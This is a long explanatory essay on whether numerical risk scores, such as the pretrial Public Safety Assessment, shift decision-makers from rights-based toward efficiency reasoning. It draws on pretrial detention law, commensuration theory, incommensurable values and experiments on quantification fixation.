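# Do numerical AI scores change the moral reasoning of the people who decide cases?

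## What it means for a score to change a moral frame

Soon after an arrest, an American judge has to decide whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. Many judges now have a risk assessment when they decide, a tool that scores how likely a person is to cause or suffer a specified bad outcome. A score is a number that a model assigns to a person or case, such as a 30% chance of missing a court date, and the judge is free to ignore it. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the number of US defendants assessed with such tools before trial at over one million a year. Lenders, employers and welfare offices have similar arrangements, in which a model scores an applicant or a family and a human with authority over the case decides.

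Much of the research on these tools examines whether the scores are accurate and fair across groups. How the scores affect the person who reads them is a separate question. A judge who sees defendants as probabilities might gradually think more about which decision gives the best total outcome and less about what this particular defendant is owed. To test this, researchers must first settle what would count as a change in a judge's moral reasoning rather than in the judge's beliefs about the facts.

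### One file, with and without a score

In four Utah counties, judges made the first decision about release from a file, with no hearing and nobody speaking for either side. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the file held the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up online. For about half the defendants, whom the researchers picked at random, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA rates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and includes a yes-or-no flag for violence.

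The model behind these scores is simple. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the organisation that trains courts in the tool, lists nine inputs, all about age, the current charge or the defendant's record. The builders chose them by searching about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions for the facts that best predicted the three outcomes, according to APPR's web page *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than the current wave of AI, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026) finds that most risk tools now in use are of this older kind.

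*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the tool's point table and studies its use in Dane County, Wisconsin. A 30-year-old man arrested for a non-violent offence might already have a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and two missed court dates in the past two years. He would get 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 4 for the missed dates, and those 6 points would give him a missed-court score of 5. His record would also earn 6 points on the new-arrest scale, where 6 points give a score of 4. In Dane County, a separate matrix recommended release on a signed promise if both scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise, so the advice for this man would be cash bail. With one missed court date instead of two, both his scores would be 4, and the advice would be release.

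### What a probability leaves open

Somebody had to decide that 5 was the cut-off. APPR insists that the PSA recommends neither release nor detention, and that each jurisdiction must write its own matrix. In Utah, that distinction was hard to see because the judge's copy showed the scores and the recommendation together. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about probabilities in general. Data cannot settle whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending counts as high risk, or whether violent crime deserves a lower cut-off, because these are choices about values. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants*, asks what statistical risk of future crime would justify even short-term detention, and leaves open the possibility that none would.

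A risk score also forecasts only what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, not what will happen if the judge sets cash bail. Imai and colleagues sort defendants by what would happen under both options: some would stay out of trouble either way, some would be rearrested either way, some would be rearrested only if released, and some only if the judge set bail. A judge cannot tell from a high score whether bail would keep a defendant from crime or have no effect on him, and safety is a reason to set bail only in the first case.

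Suppose 3% of defendants would be arrested for a violent felony if released. Pollanen shows that for a "high risk" label for violence to be right even half the time, the tool would have to flag those defendants at about 32 times the rate of everyone else. He puts existing tools at between 2 and 6 times. At the top of that range, the label is right about 16% of the time, so a court would have to detain six or seven flagged people to prevent one violent offence. A judge should want to know this, but she would still have to decide whether six or seven is too many.

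### Totals and entitlements

Stevenson and Mayson open *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* by asking whether it is worth jailing ten people for thirty days each to avert one armed robbery, when nobody knows which of the ten would commit it. Anyone who compares 300 days in jail with one robbery is using efficiency reasoning, which judges a decision by the total good or harm it produces for the resources used. Stevenson and Mayson also imagine a reader who would jail none of the ten, on the grounds that the state may not lock up a responsible adult merely for what he might do. That reader is using rights-based reasoning, which judges a decision by what the individual is owed, even when another choice would produce a better total.

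Under efficiency reasoning, a judge should detain a defendant when p × H exceeds L, where p is the probability of harm if the defendant goes free, H is the weight on that harm, and L is the weight on his liberty. The rule assumes that harm and liberty can be put on one scale, a step sociologists call commensuration. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives a version of this rule for courts. It defines the value of a detention policy as the violent crime it prevents minus a constant c for each person it detains, with c measured in units of crime prevented. The best policy is then to detain exactly those people whose p is above c, which is L divided by H in the notation used here.

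Suppose H is 100 and L is 30, so the threshold is 0.30. A judge reads the file and puts p at 0.40. She detains the defendant because 0.40 × 100 is 40, which is more than 30. She then sees a score and lowers p to 0.25. If nothing else changes, the product falls to 25 and she releases him. But suppose the score's focus on risk also makes her care twice as much about preventing harm, so H rises to 200. The product is now 50, and she still detains him, even though her new information is better and favours him. An observer who saw only her two decisions would conclude that the score had no effect.

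The threshold in the second case is 0.15, and she would have reached the same threshold if H had stayed at 100 and L had dropped to 15. An observer can infer only the ratio of the two weights from a judge's decisions, and so can't tell whether the judge has become more afraid of crime or has come to care less about liberty.

Efficiency reasoning weighs the crimes that detention prevents against its other effects, including the jail beds and court time it uses and the jobs that detainees lose. It can therefore favour release, and a judge who releases people because the jail is expensive is reasoning about efficiency too. Stevenson and Mayson asked members of the public how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median answer was one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. By those answers, a month's detention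 is justified only if it can be expected to prevent a crime at least as bad as an aggravated assault. Yet in a study of one widely used tool, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for violence within a month. Judges may weigh these harms quite differently from laypeople answering about imagined situations, but the figures show that someone who reasoned only about efficiency could end up detaining almost nobody. If judges detain more people after seeing scores, that alone does not show that they have moved towards efficiency.

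A rights constraint, by contrast, forbids detention unless the state has proved some legal ground for it, whatever p is. The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether American law contains such a constraint in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The appeals court had held that due process rules out locking people up simply to prevent future crimes. The Supreme Court reversed, denying that the Constitution lays down any such "categorical imperative" and holding that a sufficiently weighty public interest can outweigh an individual's liberty. Justice Marshall, dissenting, imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the violent crime and that much of it happens at night, and then imposing a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job. He objected that such statistics, even if sound, are the wrong kind of reason for confining a person who has done nothing.

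The weighing that the majority allowed is available only in some cases, however. The U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) lets a federal judge hold a detention hearing only in certain kinds of case, such as crimes of violence and serious drug charges, or where there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee or obstruct justice. Clear and convincing evidence must support the facts behind a finding of danger. If a model gives a shoplifter who poses no such risk a 90% chance of stealing again, the judge still cannot hold a detention hearing. A very large L would produce the same result in most ordinary cases, but a large enough H would outweigh any finite L and would not remove a constraint.

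### Four things a score could change

A score could change the judge's belief about p, as its designers intend. If she lowers her estimate from 0.40 to 0.25 and releases the man, she has learned something about him, but her values have not changed.

A score could change a decision weight, which is how strongly one consideration affects a person's decision when her beliefs about the facts stay the same. This happened when H doubled.

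The score could affect whether she applies the constraint at all. With a 5 out of 6 on the screen, she may go straight to asking how dangerous the man is and never ask whether his charge permits a detention hearing.

And it could change the reasons she states afterwards, so that an order which would once have described his conduct now cites his score.

A moral frame is the set of considerations a person treats as relevant to a decision, and how they bear on it. A new belief about p does not change the frame, however much it affects the outcome. Changes in the weights, the use of the constraint and the stated reasons do concern the frame. Stated reasons are the least closely tied to it, because a judge can start using the language of risk and still decide cases exactly as before.

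The final decision alone rarely shows which of these has happened. In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues report that 52.7% of the cases in which the judge did not see the PSA ended in cash bail even though the tool would have recommended release. When the judge did see it, the figure was 46.1%. The scores may have lowered the judges' estimates of risk. They may also have made release feel easier to defend, which would be a shift in the weights, or some judges may have just followed the printed advice. To decide between these explanations, a researcher needs to know what the judges believed about p, or at least have a good proxy for it. For that reason, Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, collected risk estimates from some participants and decisions from others.

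### How researchers measure moral reasoning

Psychologists have more direct measures, though they developed them for other purposes. The best known is the sacrificial dilemma, in which a participant says whether it is acceptable to harm one person in order to save several. Researchers count a "yes" as reasoning from outcomes and a "no" as respect for a right or duty. The outcomes in these stories are usually certain, so they leave out the probability, p, that matters so much in court. The scoring is also crude, because someone who cares a great deal about saving the group and someone who is merely untroubled by hurting the one will both answer "yes".

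Process dissociation is a technique for telling those two people apart. It pairs each dilemma with a version in which the harm is no longer worth it. In one version, for example, hurting a man would stop a bomb that would kill many people, and in the other it would stop a prank with paint. Let A be the share of paint-type cases in which a participant rejects the harm, and B the share of bomb-type cases. Sensitivity to outcomes is U = A − B, and the inclination to reject harm regardless of outcomes is D = B ÷ (1 − U). A participant with A at 90% and B at 60% has a U of 0.30 and a D of about 0.86. Another, with 70% and 40%, has the same U and a D of about 0.57. The two are equally sensitive to outcomes, but the second is less inclined to reject harm. On ordinary dilemmas, like the bomb cases, the second would look more devoted to good outcomes, because that participant accepts harm in 60% of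 them and the first in only 40%.

This improvement is relevant to the worry about scores because a judge could lose respect for defendants' rights without becoming more concerned for the general good. But U and D describe a person's tendency over a whole set of stories, so they cannot show how a judge handled a single case. D also does not distinguish between a considered belief in rights, a gut aversion to harm and a preference for doing nothing.

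Researchers who want to stay closer to real cases can code the written reasons for decisions. They define categories, such as public safety or the presumption of innocence, have several readers sort the passages independently, and check how well the readers agree. This method picks up considerations that questionnaires leave out. It cannot show whether a judge decided for the stated reasons or came up with them afterward, and in court the law prescribes much of the wording. The law also determines which decisions judges have to explain. The U.S. Code requires written findings and a statement of reasons when a federal judge orders detention, but a release order only has to set out the conditions and warn the defendant about violating them. Researchers who code these orders will therefore have a full set of reasons for detention but very few for release.

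## How scoring makes different people comparable

A risk assessment puts defendants on one scale before a judge weighs harm against liberty. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. Prices and exam marks are everyday examples. Scoring a person takes several steps, and each step loses something different.

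### Four applicants for one flat

A hypothetical housing office has one empty ground-floor flat and four applicants. Amina shares a single room with her two children, one of whom has asthma. Bruno uses a wheelchair and lives on the third floor of a building with no lift. Carol has waited nine years in a small but sound flat. Dev used to live in the empty flat. The office moved him out to repair it and signed a binding promise that he could come back.

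The office chooses three attributes (health, crowding and waiting time), codes each from 0 to 10, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the totals.

| Applicant | Health (× 0.5) | Crowding (× 0.3) | Waiting (× 0.2) | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Amina | 4 | 9 | 1 | 4.9 | 2 |
| Carol | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Dev | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 4 |

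Dev's promise was lost when the office chose the attributes, because no column records it. Coding turned Bruno's problem with stairs into an 8. Someone with severe heart disease might also get an 8, though a ground-floor flat would probably help that person less. The weights make one point of health worth two and a half points of waiting, and nothing in the four files supports that ratio. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, Amina would beat Bruno by 5.4 to 4.4. Under the original weights, the two have similar totals, which don't show that their circumstances are almost opposite. The ranking also leaves out that first and second place are only 0.2 apart, while second and third are 2.3 apart.

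The weights in a risk assessment are less arbitrary because they usually come from past cases. But someone still has to choose which outcome to predict, and a fact that does not help predict it gets no weight, however much it matters morally.

Changing the housing weights would not help Dev, because Amina has more points than he does in every column and would stay ahead under any set of positive weights. The office could add a column for promises and give him 5 extra points, which would bring him to 5.9 and get him the flat. But another applicant with 10 for health and 9 for crowding would have 7.7 and would get it instead, because the new column treats a promise as one more kind of need, which greater needs can outweigh. To protect everyone with such a promise, the bonus would have to exceed 10, the highest total that anyone can get from the other columns. With a bonus that large, the office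 might as well drop the column, honour its promises first and then rank everyone else.

The procedure still has advantages. It works as well for 4,000 applicants as for four, and a councillor's cousin gets no extra points. Salais (2016), in *Quantification and Objectivity*, describes this kind of justice as equal treatment, in which nobody profits from favouritism or can complain of partiality. Dev did get equal treatment, but he was entitled to something else.

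### What a total cannot depend on

If Dev's letter were forged, his total would still be 0.9. The economist Amartya Sen uses "informational basis" to mean the information on which a judgement directly depends. In a passage that Salais quotes, Sen adds that the truth or falsehood of anything else "cannot directly influence the correctness of the judgment". To test whether a fact belongs to a procedure's informational basis, one can change only that fact and see whether the verdict could ever change.

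Sen (1999), in *Freedom and the Foundations of Justice*, gives the example of a woman called Annapurna, who has one gardening job to offer and three unemployed people who want it. Dinu is the poorest. Bishanno has only recently become poor and is the unhappiest. Rogini has a chronic illness that she could cure with the wages, but she bears it cheerfully. Annapurna would get much the same work from any of them. If she looked only at income, she would hire Dinu, and if she looked only at happiness, she would hire Bishanno. She knows all three facts, so her choice depends on which of them she treats as decisive. If she had used a scoring form, its designer would have made that decision before she met any of the applicants.

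Every procedure for making collective decisions leaves out some information. Sen (2011) points out in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that majority voting counts votes without directly taking into account how poor the voters are or how strongly they feel.

Some facts that the score doesn't count directly can still affect it through their consequences. Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total happiness, so a violated right matters only through the unhappiness it causes. In the same way, if the broken promise made Dev ill, his health points would rise and he might move up the table, but only because of the illness.

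Procedures built on rights exclude information, as scores do. Sen describes libertarianism as resting entirely on liberties and rights, so that it gives no direct weight to anyone's happiness. Similarly, under the federal detention statute, a shoplifter's high score is not a ground for a hearing. A critic of scores therefore has to show that the information they leave out is something this particular decision ought to depend on.

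This is a logical argument about procedures. It predicts what decision-makers will do only if we also assume that people who read a total stop considering whatever it omits. The housing officer still has Dev's letter in the file. She may read it and give him the flat, in which case her judgement has a wider informational basis than the score does, or she may never open the file. Experiments on quantification fixation, the tendency to favour the option that is better on whichever attribute is given as a number, come closer to testing this assumption than anything in Sen's argument does.

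Salais discusses a case in which the premise seems to fail. In Frederick Wiseman's documentary *Welfare*, filmed in an American welfare office, an applicant and an employee clash over a request for help that the applicant's situation would justify but that does not fit the rules. The employee wants to do the right thing but cannot grant the request, and the scene is painful for them both. The procedure controlled the outcome, but the employee still felt that the outcome was wrong. One scene cannot show how often that happens, or whether the feeling lasts after years in the job.

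### Land that was not for sale

The people being measured may also reject the scale. From 1947 to 1981 the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams in the American West, lobbied for the Orme Dam, which would have stood where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in central Arizona. It would have flooded about 15,000 acres of the Fort McDowell Yavapai reservation, which covered fewer than 25,000. Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* follows three groups through the dispute: the Bureau's older engineers, its younger planners and the Yavapai.

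The older engineers had championed the dam on its technical merits for forty years. The planners wanted to make the Bureau's decisions more rational and more democratic. McCool's review of *The Struggle for Water* quotes Espeland as saying they had "a commitment to commensuration". Such a planner tries to include every affected interest in the analysis, including those the engineers had ignored, and so needs a way to compare them.

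The Yavapai told the officials that their land was not for sale. According to Dobbin's (1999) review of the same book, the planners assumed that the Yavapai were bargaining for more money. The engineers could not understand why the Yavapai were indifferent to the dam's benefits, and kept repeating the same points. The Yavapai saw the land as part of their heritage, which nobody could buy or sell, and seemed baffled that federal agents did not know this.

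The Yavapai were stating a constraint, but the planners interpreted it as a very large L, in the notation of the detention rule. An official whose method can represent only quantities will keep raising the offer and may take each refusal as evidence of a higher price.

The community voted against selling, and the Bureau never built the dam. McCool credits both the tribe and an alienated group of "number-crunching bureaucrats" for the outcome. The Yavapai had refused to treat the land as something they might exchange, but they did not object to quantities in general. In 1990, High Country News reports, they settled a claim to water with the US government for 36,000 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot).

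Espeland's book is a historical case study of a dispute over land rather than a decision about one person. It offers evidence about the reasons people gave and how others interpreted them, but it does not isolate the effect of commensuration. The older engineers misunderstood the Yavapai too, although McCool associates them with loyalty and an engineering ethos rather than with the planners' methods. Professional commitment to the dam may explain as much of the misunderstanding as any habit of putting values on a scale.

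### Comparing without a common unit

Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure, but they disagree about what that means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some, including Ruth Chang, use the word when people can rank two things but cannot say by how much one is better. Others, including Joseph Raz, reserve it for things that cannot be ranked at all.

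Suppose a careful officer reads Bruno's and Amina's files and concludes that neither has the stronger claim. If the claims were exactly equal, any small addition to one, such as another month of waiting for Bruno, would make it the stronger. If the officer adds the month and still finds neither stronger, the claims were not equal, and Raz would conclude that they are incommensurable. Numerical totals can't express this, because one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal. The table puts Bruno ahead by 0.2, and a reader can't tell whether his claim is slightly stronger or the claims are incommensurable and the totals merely differ.

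Chang replies that options can be compared without a unit, because someone can know that saving a child is better than saving a painting without knowing how many times better. She also argues that when neither option is better and they are not equal, they may still be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. If she is right, the officer's difficulty over Bruno and Amina does not rule out a reasoned comparison of their claims, but that does not support the figure of 0.2.

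Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that different goods call for different attitudes, such as respect for persons and mere use for commodities. She thinks that where there is no single scale, a rational person has to choose by some means other than comparing the merits of the options. On this view, the planners at Fort McDowell would have been wrong to value the land by asking for a price even if they had got the price right.

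Chang considers a similar case in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*. A billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Chang separates whether being a friend requires her to refuse from whether the friendship and the money are comparable, and both could be true. She might refuse because the friendship is worth far more than the money, in which case her refusal would not be evidence that the two cannot be compared.

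Whether two people's needs can be compared is also a separate question from whether either person has a right. The housing officer may be quite certain that Bruno needs the flat more than Dev does, yet the office still owes it to Dev. Conversely, Amina's claim and Bruno's may be impossible to rank even though neither of them has a right to the flat. Someone can therefore worry that scores crowd out rights without having to prove that values are incommensurable. Even if all values are comparable, it does not follow that promises may be broken whenever the comparison favours it.

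Even without scores, courts face the problem of comparing different kinds of reasons. *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, an article on adjudication and trade disputes, argues that in some important public policy cases the relevant reasons cannot all be ranked on one scale, and that courts often fail to confront this. A score would make that failure easier to overlook, because the judge would already have a ranking in front of her. Whether judges do overlook it more often when they have scores is an empirical question.

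### From a ranking to a maximum

Even if a score makes people comparable, it does not follow that anyone should maximise a total. Sen divides utilitarianism into three claims: that choices should be judged by their consequences, that consequences should be judged by people's utility, and that utilities should simply be added together. A judge can accept that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing a court date and still reject all three claims.

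The housing office could give the flat to the highest scorer, or it could hold a lottery among everyone above 4 if it thought a gap of 0.2 was too small to justify preferring Bruno. It could also treat a low total as a reason to check whether the form had missed something, which would lead the officer to look again at Dev's case. Even choosing the highest scorer might not do the most good, because the table measures need, and the neediest person may not be the one this flat would help most.

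In Annapurna's case, the income figures that identify Dinu as the poorest would support hiring him for the sake of equality, even if someone else would gain more from the wages. A legislature could similarly use a probability to protect people, by forbidding judges to detain anyone whose risk is below some level, however cheap a jail bed is. The probability would then limit what the state may do to a person to achieve a better total outcome.

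Some rights are very hard to enforce without numbers. In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about grand juries in a Texas county where Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population. Over eleven years the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves such a count, is the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12. The shortfall of 349 was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court held that these figures were enough evidence of discrimination to require an answer from the state, and that the state had failed to rebut them.

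Nobody could have seen this by studying one summons. The calculation depends on commensuration, because it treats 870 different people as interchangeable and ignores all but one of their attributes. Yet the Court used it to find out whether officials had violated a right, not to maximise anything.

The right in *Castaneda* concerns how officials treated one group relative to another, so a common measure helps to prove a violation. Dev's right depends on whether the office promised him the flat, not on how it treated the other three applicants, and comparing him with them can only distract from the promise. If scores do weaken rights-based reasoning, entitlements like his seem the most likely to suffer, including a defendant's right not to be jailed without a legal ground. The same data may even strengthen claims to equal treatment.

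### A penal system that manages groups

In 1992 the legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon argued that American criminal justice was moving from judging individuals to managing groups. They called this change the new penology, and writers also call it actuarial justice, after the actuaries who calculate insurance risks. Lynch summarises their account in *Waste Managers?* (1998). Officials had begun to talk about risk and probability instead of diagnosis or moral wrongdoing. Their aim had shifted from punishing or reforming individuals to identifying and managing dangerous classes of people. They had also adopted techniques suited to this aim, such as drug testing and statistical methods for setting risk levels.

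Under the older approach, a court that wanted to punish or reform someone had to know why he had committed a crime. A manager of risk cares much less about the cause than about the rate. Slingeneyer (2007), in *The new penology*, explains that crime becomes a normal hazard, like illness or unemployment, which the system tries to predict and keep at a tolerable level. Officials give the offender a risk profile and describe him by the statistics of his group. This resembles the coding of Bruno's stairs as an 8, but across a whole institution. In the bleakest version, which Feeley and Simon compare to waste management, officials give up on reforming the people they regard as dangerous and try to contain them at the lowest possible cost.

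Feeley and Simon offered this as a framework for interpreting changes they thought were under way. Slingeneyer stresses that it is neither a doctrine about how to punish nor the only available explanation. Feeley and Simon later acknowledged that politicians, the media and the public had not adopted the new language and still saw crime as a moral matter.

The timing makes it harder to argue that scores caused the shift that Feeley and Simon describe. Lynch notes that professionals have used statistical formulas to predict behaviour since the 1930s, well before that shift. Using them to decide whom to control, rather than whom to treat, may be new. Support for rehabilitation also collapsed in the 1970s, California largely abolished discretionary parole release, caseloads grew, and the industrial jobs that parolees used to get disappeared. An agency with too many clients and nothing to offer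 them has reason to sort people by risk, whatever it thinks about their rights. The managerial outlook may have created the demand for scores rather than resulted from them.

Lynch studied a parole office in central California to see whether the new approach had reached the people who handled cases. Management wanted agents to act as actuarial risk managers, but the agents saw themselves as law enforcement officers. They preferred to assess each parolee individually and by intuition, and they actively subverted directives meant to reorder their priorities. They seem to have doubted that the official methods worked, rather than objecting to risk management in principle. The study provides direct evidence of what decision-makers did and the reasons they gave, but only from one office. It shows that an institution can adopt the language of risk while its staff keep another moral frame. Because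 it had no comparison group, it cannot show what the same agents would have thought without the risk policy.

The way of thinking that the agents kept did not especially protect parolees either. Lynch found that popular talk about crime shaped the agents' priorities, at a time when politicians were competing to be tough on crime. An agent who sets aside a risk level because he trusts his own reading of a man's character is judging him as an individual, but may give no thought to what the man is owed.

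## Why the attribute given as a number gets more weight

The parole agents in Lynch's study preferred their own judgement to the official risk levels. Other decision-makers may read the whole file, take all of it seriously, and still give extra weight to whatever appears in it as a number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, looked for this tendency in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, and registered their analyses in advance. (The lead author is the behavioural scientist Linda Chang, not the philosopher Ruth Chang.)

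Nearly all the experiments had the same design. Participants chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers picked at random which attribute to show as a number, and showed the other in words, icons or bars that gave the same information as a number would. Participants were more likely to choose an option when the attribute it was better on was the one shown as a number, an effect called quantification fixation.

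| Option | Chose it when its strong point was the number | Chose it when its weak point was the number | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating but a higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern with a better management grade but a worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site with better connections but worse sustainability | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
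| Worker with a better maths score but a worse angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Used car in better condition but less safe | 62.8% | 23.6% | 39.2 |

The effect appeared even when participants had a reason to choose carefully. Most were online workers who earned about 30 cents for a two-minute survey. But the maths and angles scores belonged to real people, and participants earned a bonus that depended on how well the person they hired had done in a trivia quiz. The maths score better predicted quiz results, and participants who saw the angles score as the number earned 6% less than those who saw the maths score as the number. The effect was also large in an experiment that made people wait ten seconds before choosing. The weakest result came from a field trial in which 236 Facebook and Instagram users voted on which charity should get $1,000. The difference was 12.7 points, but with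 so few voters it could have been chance. None of the experiments recruited judges or caseworkers.

### A change in weights or in beliefs

In the promotion experiment, 2,000 people imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the firm. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. When the researchers used words instead of numbers, they gave participants a key showing that "almost certain" meant 95% and "likely" meant 70%.

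When only advancement was given as a number, 44.2% chose the engineer more likely to advance, compared with 21.8% when only retention was. With both attributes in numbers, 27.9% chose that engineer, and with both in words, 32.7% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The distortion therefore came from mixing the formats, so giving both attributes as numbers might correct it.

The first engineer is 15 points ahead on advancement and 20 points behind on retention. If people simply weigh up the points, they will choose him only if they value one point of advancement more than about 1.33 (20 ÷ 15) points of retention. About 28% of participants chose him when both attributes were shown as numbers, and 44% did when only advancement was. Since the key kept the facts the same, this looks like a change in decision weights.

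Some of the effect may still be a change in beliefs. *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* reports that, in a later version of the promotion choice, the median participant took "almost certain" to mean 90% and "likely" to mean 75%. Both misreadings shrink the gap for whichever attribute is given in words, from 15 points to 10 for advancement and from 20 to 15 for retention. A smaller perceived gap would lead people to give that attribute less weight even if their values stayed the same.

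To check for this, the researchers asked some participants in a conference experiment to compare the gap between two numbers with the gap between two bars before they chose. Of those asked, 77.6% correctly said the gaps were equal. Being asked did not detectably change their choices, and the effect across the whole experiment was about 29 points, so misreading can't explain most of it. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its participants set lower reservation prices (the limit at which a person will trade) when medium and high likelihoods were given in words, and differences in how they translated the words did not account for this.

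### Comparison fluency

A reader can compare a 90% chance with a 70% chance by subtracting, but she has to work out what "highly likely" and "likely" mean before she can compare them. Comparison fluency is how easy it is, and feels, to judge the difference between two values. Chang and colleagues propose that people are more sensitive to the size of a difference when the values are numbers, and so rely more on an attribute given as a number when they choose.

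The proposal adds to an older theory of evaluability, which is how well a person can judge whether a value is good or bad. In that theory, evaluability depends on whether she sees the options together, what she knows about the range of possible values, and whether she has an innate sense of the scale, as people do for temperature. Chang and colleagues kept these the same for both attributes and still found an effect, so they argue that ease of comparison matters too.

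The effect also appeared when participants saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it, much as a judge usually decides about one defendant at a time. When the expensive, highly rated hotel's rating was given as a number, 72.4% of participants chose to book it, compared with 40.2% when its price was given as a number. The format made no detectable difference for the cheap hotel with an average rating. Participants knew the range of possible prices and ratings, just as a judge knows that the PSA's scores run from 1 to 6.

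The most direct test of comparison fluency made the numbers harder to use. Two thousand people voted on which of two parks a city should build. One scored 75 out of 100 for benefit to the community and 25 for efficiency, and the other had the opposite scores. Voters saw one attribute as a number and the other as a bar. With these round numbers, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was the number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. Other voters saw the numbers as the equivalent fractions 51/68 and 23/92. Among them, 72.7% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was the number, and 78.4% did when efficiency was. The fractions changed a 9-point advantage for the attribute given as a number into a 6-point disadvantage, presumably because a bar is easier to compare than an awkward fraction. In a second version with different scores, though, hard fractions only reduced the advantage,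 from about 34 points to 25.

Voters moved away from efficiency when community benefit was given as a number, so presenting an attribute as a number does not in itself push people towards efficiency. The vote also did not involve anyone's rights, and efficiency reasoning takes both community benefit and efficiency into account.

If ease is the cause, people who are comfortable with numbers should show more fixation. Chang and colleagues tested this with 602 American adults, who chose between two environmental charities knowing that a real dollar would go to the one they picked. One charity had the better score for accountability and finance, and the other for culture and community. The average effect was 30 points, and each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort with numbers was associated with an effect about 10 points larger. Performance on a short test of numerical skill made no detectable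 difference. The researchers could not randomly assign comfort with numbers, so a related trait may be responsible.

Chang and colleagues also asked participants in two experiments how easy they found each kind of information, and how comfortable and confident they felt with it. Those ratings statistically accounted for 4.0 of the 29.5 points of effect in one experiment and 6.4 of 35.4 in the other. Either most of the effect has other causes, or a few survey questions measure ease poorly. The researchers acknowledge that the effect probably has several causes, and that they cannot separate how easy a comparison is from how easy it feels.

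### Other explanations

People might take a number as a hint that the attribute matters, because someone chose to measure it. Researchers tested this by showing 500 people how a restaurant's price and travel time would appear, with the values left blank, and asking which mattered more. When price was to be shown as a number, 72.4% said price, compared with 76.4% when travel time was to be the number. In a separate experiment with the same kind of restaurants, the format shifted actual choices by 26 points.

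People's choices therefore changed even though their stated priorities did not. If judges are similar, a judge could give liberty less weight in her decisions and still sincerely say that she cares about it as much as ever, so asking about her values would not reveal the change. A court's risk score may also be a stronger hint of importance than a restaurant's price, because someone in authority has adopted the tool and put its output in the case file.

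Numbers don't seem to get more weight just because they look more precise. Replacing an estimate of $35 with a range of $25 to $45 did not weaken the effect. The effect also persisted when the number was a grade range such as 93–97% and the alternative was a familiar letter grade.

The evidence on memory is less clear. Participants recalled 93.3% of the numerical values and 91.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who remembered one attribute better were no more likely to favour it, but 81.5% of participants remembered both kinds equally well, which left little variation to study. They also had the information in front of them when they chose. A judge who reads a stack of files in the morning and rules on them in the afternoon depends more on memory, and might be more affected by a number that is easier to remember.

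### Vivid stories and dull numbers

Psychologists have often described numbers as pallid, and people tend to feel more for one identifiable victim than for a statistic about many. This is a well-known reason to expect the opposite result, that a sentence about a defendant's daughter would count for more than his 30% chance of missing court.

Chang and colleagues answer that a number may arouse little feeling and still be very useful for making a trade-off. That seems right, but their experiments did not compare numbers with stories. They compared them with stars, bars and phrases such as "moderate", which are no more vivid than a percentage. The results therefore don't show whether a number would still get more weight than a vivid description.

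The vivid details a judge gets depend on the procedure. In the Utah files that Imai and colleagues studied, any vivid detail was likely to be about the alleged crime, because it usually came from the arresting officer. At a hearing, a defence lawyer can describe the job and family the defendant stands to lose.

Research on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, also gives the objection some support. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, gave 108 students problems that described the same outcome as either a gain or a loss, such as 200 of 600 people saved or 400 dead. On a scale from −3 to +3, the less numerate students gave the certain option an average of 0.73 when it was described as a gain and −0.54 when it was described as a loss. The more numerate gave it 0.35 and −0.05, a difference that could be chance. Peters and Levin conclude that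 less numerate people respond more to the wording, while more numerate people combine the numbers. A later repeat of four earlier numeracy experiments had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Three of the four effects held up when the researchers compared a more numerate group with a less numerate one.

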